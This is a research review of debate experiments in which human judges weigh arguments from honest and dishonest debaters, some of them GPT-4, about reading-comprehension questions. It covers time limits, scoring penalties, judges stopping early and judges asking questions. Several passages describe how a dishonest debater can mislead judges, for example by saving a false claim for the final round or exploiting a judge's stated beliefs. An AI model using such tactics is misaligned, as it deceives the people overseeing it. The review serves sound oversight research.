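In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody rebutted them. They paid professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. They hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each answer. For comparison, they also judged questions with only the story and the quotations.

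Judges could abstain, and at first the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the team expected, and some said they disliked looking indecisive, so the team raised the threshold to 75%. The table leaves out abstentions.

| Abstaining pays below | Shown with the story | Accuracy after first round | Accuracy after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
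| 60% | Quotations | 81% | 81% |
| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 78% | 78% |
| 75% | Quotations | 82% | 83% |
| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 82% | 83% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Sixteen judges may have been too few to detect a small benefit, but there is no sign of one. The counter-arguments changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, even though most of them addressed the other side's case. In a sample the team checked, about 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opposing argument.

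### Whether more time would have helped

While preparing the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues had a separate group of 55 workers judge questions under time limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. The limit made almost no difference, and workers with 120 seconds were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those with 90. Longer limits helped most when workers had only the story.

This is good evidence that an extra half-minute doesn't matter, but poor evidence about longer periods. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes roughly 20 minutes to read. Two full-length arguments with three quotations each total about 430 words, which alone would take more than 90 seconds to read.

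Many workers also didn't use the full 90 seconds they had. In the main experiment, the median time with the arguments was 57 seconds. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. At that rate, someone who took a minute per question and was right 65% of the time would earn an average of 41 cents a minute, while someone who took 90 seconds and was always right would earn 37 cents a minute. As long as there were more questions to answer, workers had a financial reason to hurry, and a longer limit would not have changed that.

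Judges took longer when they were not rushed. In the pilot for the two-turn study, judges gave their first two answers with no time limit and no access to the story. The better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening material and 56 seconds on the counter-arguments. They could then consult the story for up to five minutes before giving a final answer, which took a median of 117 seconds. The 90-second limit in the earlier study therefore probably forced careful readers to skip something.

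But slower judges are not always more accurate. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, average time per question did not correlate with accuracy, perhaps because people slow down when they are struggling. OpenAI's physics judges spent about an hour on some debates and still could not decide them reliably.

Practice seems to have helped the Mechanical Turk workers a little. They saw the correct answer after every question, and their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. The gain was similar when they had only the story, so they probably got better at searching a text quickly or guessing the answer rather than at weighing arguments.

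### Why the NYU debates came out differently

Michael and colleagues found that debate did help, and they suggest three reasons for the contrast:

- **Length.** Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a reply. In the earlier studies, debaters made an argument and faced one rebuttal at most.
- **Questions.** Their judges could ask debaters to clarify or support a claim.
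- **The expertise gap.** Their judges never saw the story. Judges who can skim it may learn more that way than from the debaters, and so pay the debaters little attention.

All three explanations are plausible, but the studies cannot show which one matters because all three conditions changed at once, along with several others. The NYU debaters were mostly experienced competitors, while the earlier debaters were freelance writers whose bonuses favoured deception. In the single-turn study, a writer earned 50 cents for each judge who chose a false answer and 10 cents for each who chose a true one. Judges' time with the story also differed between the two earlier studies. The two-turn study allowed five minutes per answer, although Michael and colleagues describe both studies as giving judges 90 seconds.

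The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether a second debater helps someone who has neither. In a debate about a hidden story, the debaters supply the quotations, and quotations did help in the single-turn study. So the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

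In the static debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges could not ask questions and the debate always ended after three rounds, yet they were far more accurate than people who answered unaided. Debate can therefore help without open-ended length or questions from the judge. The remaining possible explanations are the hidden story, better debaters, a third round and more carefully chosen judges.

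Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time without seeing the story, while the Mechanical Turk workers, who had arguments, quotations and the story, were right about 70% of the time. Hiding the story can explain why debate had more room to help, but it cannot easily explain the higher accuracy, because extra information should not hurt a judge who has time to use it. Some of the difference must come from the workers' haste, the weaker arguments they read, differences between the judges, or easier questions in Khan and colleagues' debates.

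Some evidence about length also comes from AI judges, though it may not apply to people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. In the one-turn experiment, the judge read one speech for each answer, either from two debaters or from two consultants. The judge was more accurate with the debaters, which had been rewarded in training for winning debates. This suggests that competition can improve arguments even when nobody gets to reply, so part of debate's benefit may not depend on the number of rounds.

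### The price of another round

NYU judges decided for themselves when to stop. Their score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Stopping after the first round cost nothing.

A well-calibrated judge who is 90% confident has an expected score of 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469 before the penalty. At 91% the expected score is −0.436, and at 92% it is −0.402. The gain from another round therefore exceeds the penalty if the round raises confidence from 90% to 92% (0.067 points), but not if it raises it only to 91% (0.033 points). Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with this kind of calculation, expecting judges to continue until they were either very confident in their answer or fairly sure that another round would be useless.

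The calculation overlooks the fact that a judge who expects to be 92% sure after the next round should already be 92% sure. A judge can reasonably expect the estimate to move, but without knowing in which direction. Suppose the next round is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate of 90% by the same amount. Moves of seven points gain 0.043 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the judge should stop. Moves of eight points gain 0.058, which is more than the penalty, so the judge should continue. At 50%, the moves have to be about 13 points to be worth the penalty. Above roughly 99.4%, even learning the answer for certain would not be worth the penalty.

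Judges therefore have to predict how informative the debaters will be. The table measures this by how much the judge's logarithmic score improved per round. Going from 50% confidence in the right answer to certainty improves the score by one bit.

| Setting | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
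| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges who reported 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every setting except human debate. Overconfidence explains much of the judges' poor scores. In human consultancies, judges who reported 74% confidence in every session, matching the panel's accuracy, would have scored −0.83 before the penalty for continuing. The penalty for three continuations, the average number, was 0.15, which would have lowered their score to −0.98. By this measure, even well-calibrated judges would have gained almost nothing from questioning a consultant for that long.

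Whether those extra rounds were a mistake depends on how much a judge's time is worth compared with accuracy. The scoring rule's penalty of 0.05 reflects one judgment of that tradeoff, and an experimenter who cares about getting a few important questions right should set it lower.

### Judges who stopped too soon

In human debates, stopping early was the more serious problem. Of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, six (25%) ended after one round and two (8%) ended right after the judge changed sides. Because the debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, a judge who stopped after one round had read no rebuttals. A judge who stopped right after changing sides gave neither debater a chance to respond to the new reasoning.

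Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, in addition to the 0.05 points they lost for it. Participants could take turns whenever they logged in, and the team set aside times each week for faster exchanges. In the "Cool War" debate, the judge apologises for a mistake made "last week", so another round sometimes meant returning days later to a story the judge had partly forgotten.

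Overconfidence also makes stopping look better than it is. A judge who believes a 95% estimate expects certainty to add only 0.29 points, about the penalty for six rounds. But when NYU judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. At that accuracy, reporting 95% earns an average of −0.58, so certainty would add 0.58 points, the penalty for nearly twelve rounds. Calibration training might therefore lead judges to stop later, without any change to the rules.

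As a more direct remedy, Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round after the first and after any change of side. They also suggest increasing the reward for being right. If a compulsory round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy in human debates would have risen from 84% to 90%.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Some judges would stay wrong, and others would abandon a correct answer when the dishonest debater got another turn. It is also unclear whether one-round verdicts were unusually bad, because Michael and colleagues do not report how many correct verdicts came after one round. If about 39 of the 154 debates ended that early, six mistakes would be no more than average. Another reason for caution is that a compulsory round of rebuttals changed almost nothing in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, although its judges could also consult the story.

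Another drawback of a fixed extra round is that if debaters know which round is last, a dishonest one can save a false claim for it, when nobody can reply. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have to argue as if another turn might follow. An experimenter could preserve this uncertainty by making the number of compulsory rounds random, with a cap so that a judge who keeps changing sides eventually has to decide.

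The remedy would be fairly easy to test. When a judge asks to stop, the software could record the verdict and then, in a random half of debates, continue for one more round without a penalty. Comparing the recorded and final verdicts within each extended debate would show the effect of the extra round. If that round corrected five verdicts in every hundred and made one correct verdict wrong, about 250 to 300 extended debates would probably be enough to detect the benefit.

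### Whether judges should ask questions

Judges can also spend their time steering the debate. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, a judge could comment after each round, for example to ask for clarification or point to a neglected issue. Accuracy was the same as in static debates, which surprised the team because questions let judges direct the debaters to the points the judges are most unsure about.

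The result does not rule out a moderate benefit. Each version had roughly 240 judgments, so the margin of error on the difference is about six points.

Michael and colleagues at NYU had formed the opposite impression in their pilots. They first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to end. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and sometimes argued about it repeatedly. Judges stayed confused about basic points. Debates often ended too early because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing they had been.

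These are impressions from pilots, without accuracy figures, and the judge's questions were not the only difference between the pilots and the later debates. In the pilots the debaters decided when to end the debate, whereas in the final protocol the judge did, and some of the improvement may have come from that change. In Khan and colleagues' study every debate lasted three rounds, so nobody could end one prematurely and judges could not have benefited in this way.

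The debaters may also explain the difference. A human debater who knows a story well can forget to explain who the characters are, and a judge's question fixes that. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and selected their most persuasive drafts, which may have left fewer basic confusions to clear up. Language models may also respond less usefully to questions. NYU judges said it was hard to get GPT-4 to provide new quotations, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 is now old, so newer models may well do better.

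Word limits could also affect whether a judge's questions help the debate. Khan and colleagues gave each debater 150 words per round. A debater who uses 60 of them to answer a judge's question has only 90 left for everything else, including the opponent's strongest point. The exchange is worthwhile if the question was a good one, but a question about a side issue makes the debate worse.

Judges also reveal what they believe when they ask questions. NYU debaters could see the judge's probabilities and comments after every round. An honest debater can use this information to correct a misunderstanding, as happened in the "Cool War" debate, but a dishonest debater can use it to encourage one. Whether questions help overall may depend on which debater makes better use of this information.

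In consultancy, questions have a clearer purpose because no opponent will raise the awkward points. Human questions may have helped there in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Debate's lead over consultancy was more clearly significant in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). With about 240 judgments per protocol, those values would correspond to leads of roughly 11 and 7 percentage points. Since debate accuracy was the same in both versions, consultancy accuracy would have been about four points higher when judges asked their own questions. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it compares human questioners with an AI one, because in the static consultancies GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person then read the transcript.

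For most experiments on judges, static debates seem the better default. They take less of each judge's time, and many people can judge the same transcript. Letting judges ask questions seems most worthwhile when the debaters are people, or when the experiment studies how well judges ask them.

### Making sure judges read the debate

Time rules can also help keep judges attentive. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time for each speech and excluded fast readers. Their software also let workers give a verdict only after they had marked all six speeches as read.

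The minimum times were there to keep judges attentive, not to test time pressure. The team did not vary the minimum between judges, so the results can't show whether slower reading improves accuracy. Overall accuracy was about 52%, however, so making judges spend time on a debate is not enough to keep them from being misled.

Excluding fast readers after the fact can bias the comparison between conditions, a risk that a minimum viewing time avoids. One of the tricks in the study was extra length, and people may skim longer speeches. If more fast readers are excluded from the longer debates, the judges who remain there will be more patient than those in the other conditions. The study excluded only 31 of 400 people for any reason, so the effect was probably small. Experimenters can check for it by reporting exclusions separately for each condition.

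Parrish and colleagues instead checked attention by including questions that any careful reader should get right. About one question in ten paired the wrong answer with an argument or quotations from an unrelated question. Workers who had answered at least five of these could not continue if their accuracy on them fell below 60%, and about 6% of workers lost access this way. Unlike a minimum viewing time, these checks catch people who leave a page open without reading it. But a judge can notice an argument about the wrong topic at a glance, so passing does not show that they read closely enough to spot a missing rebuttal.
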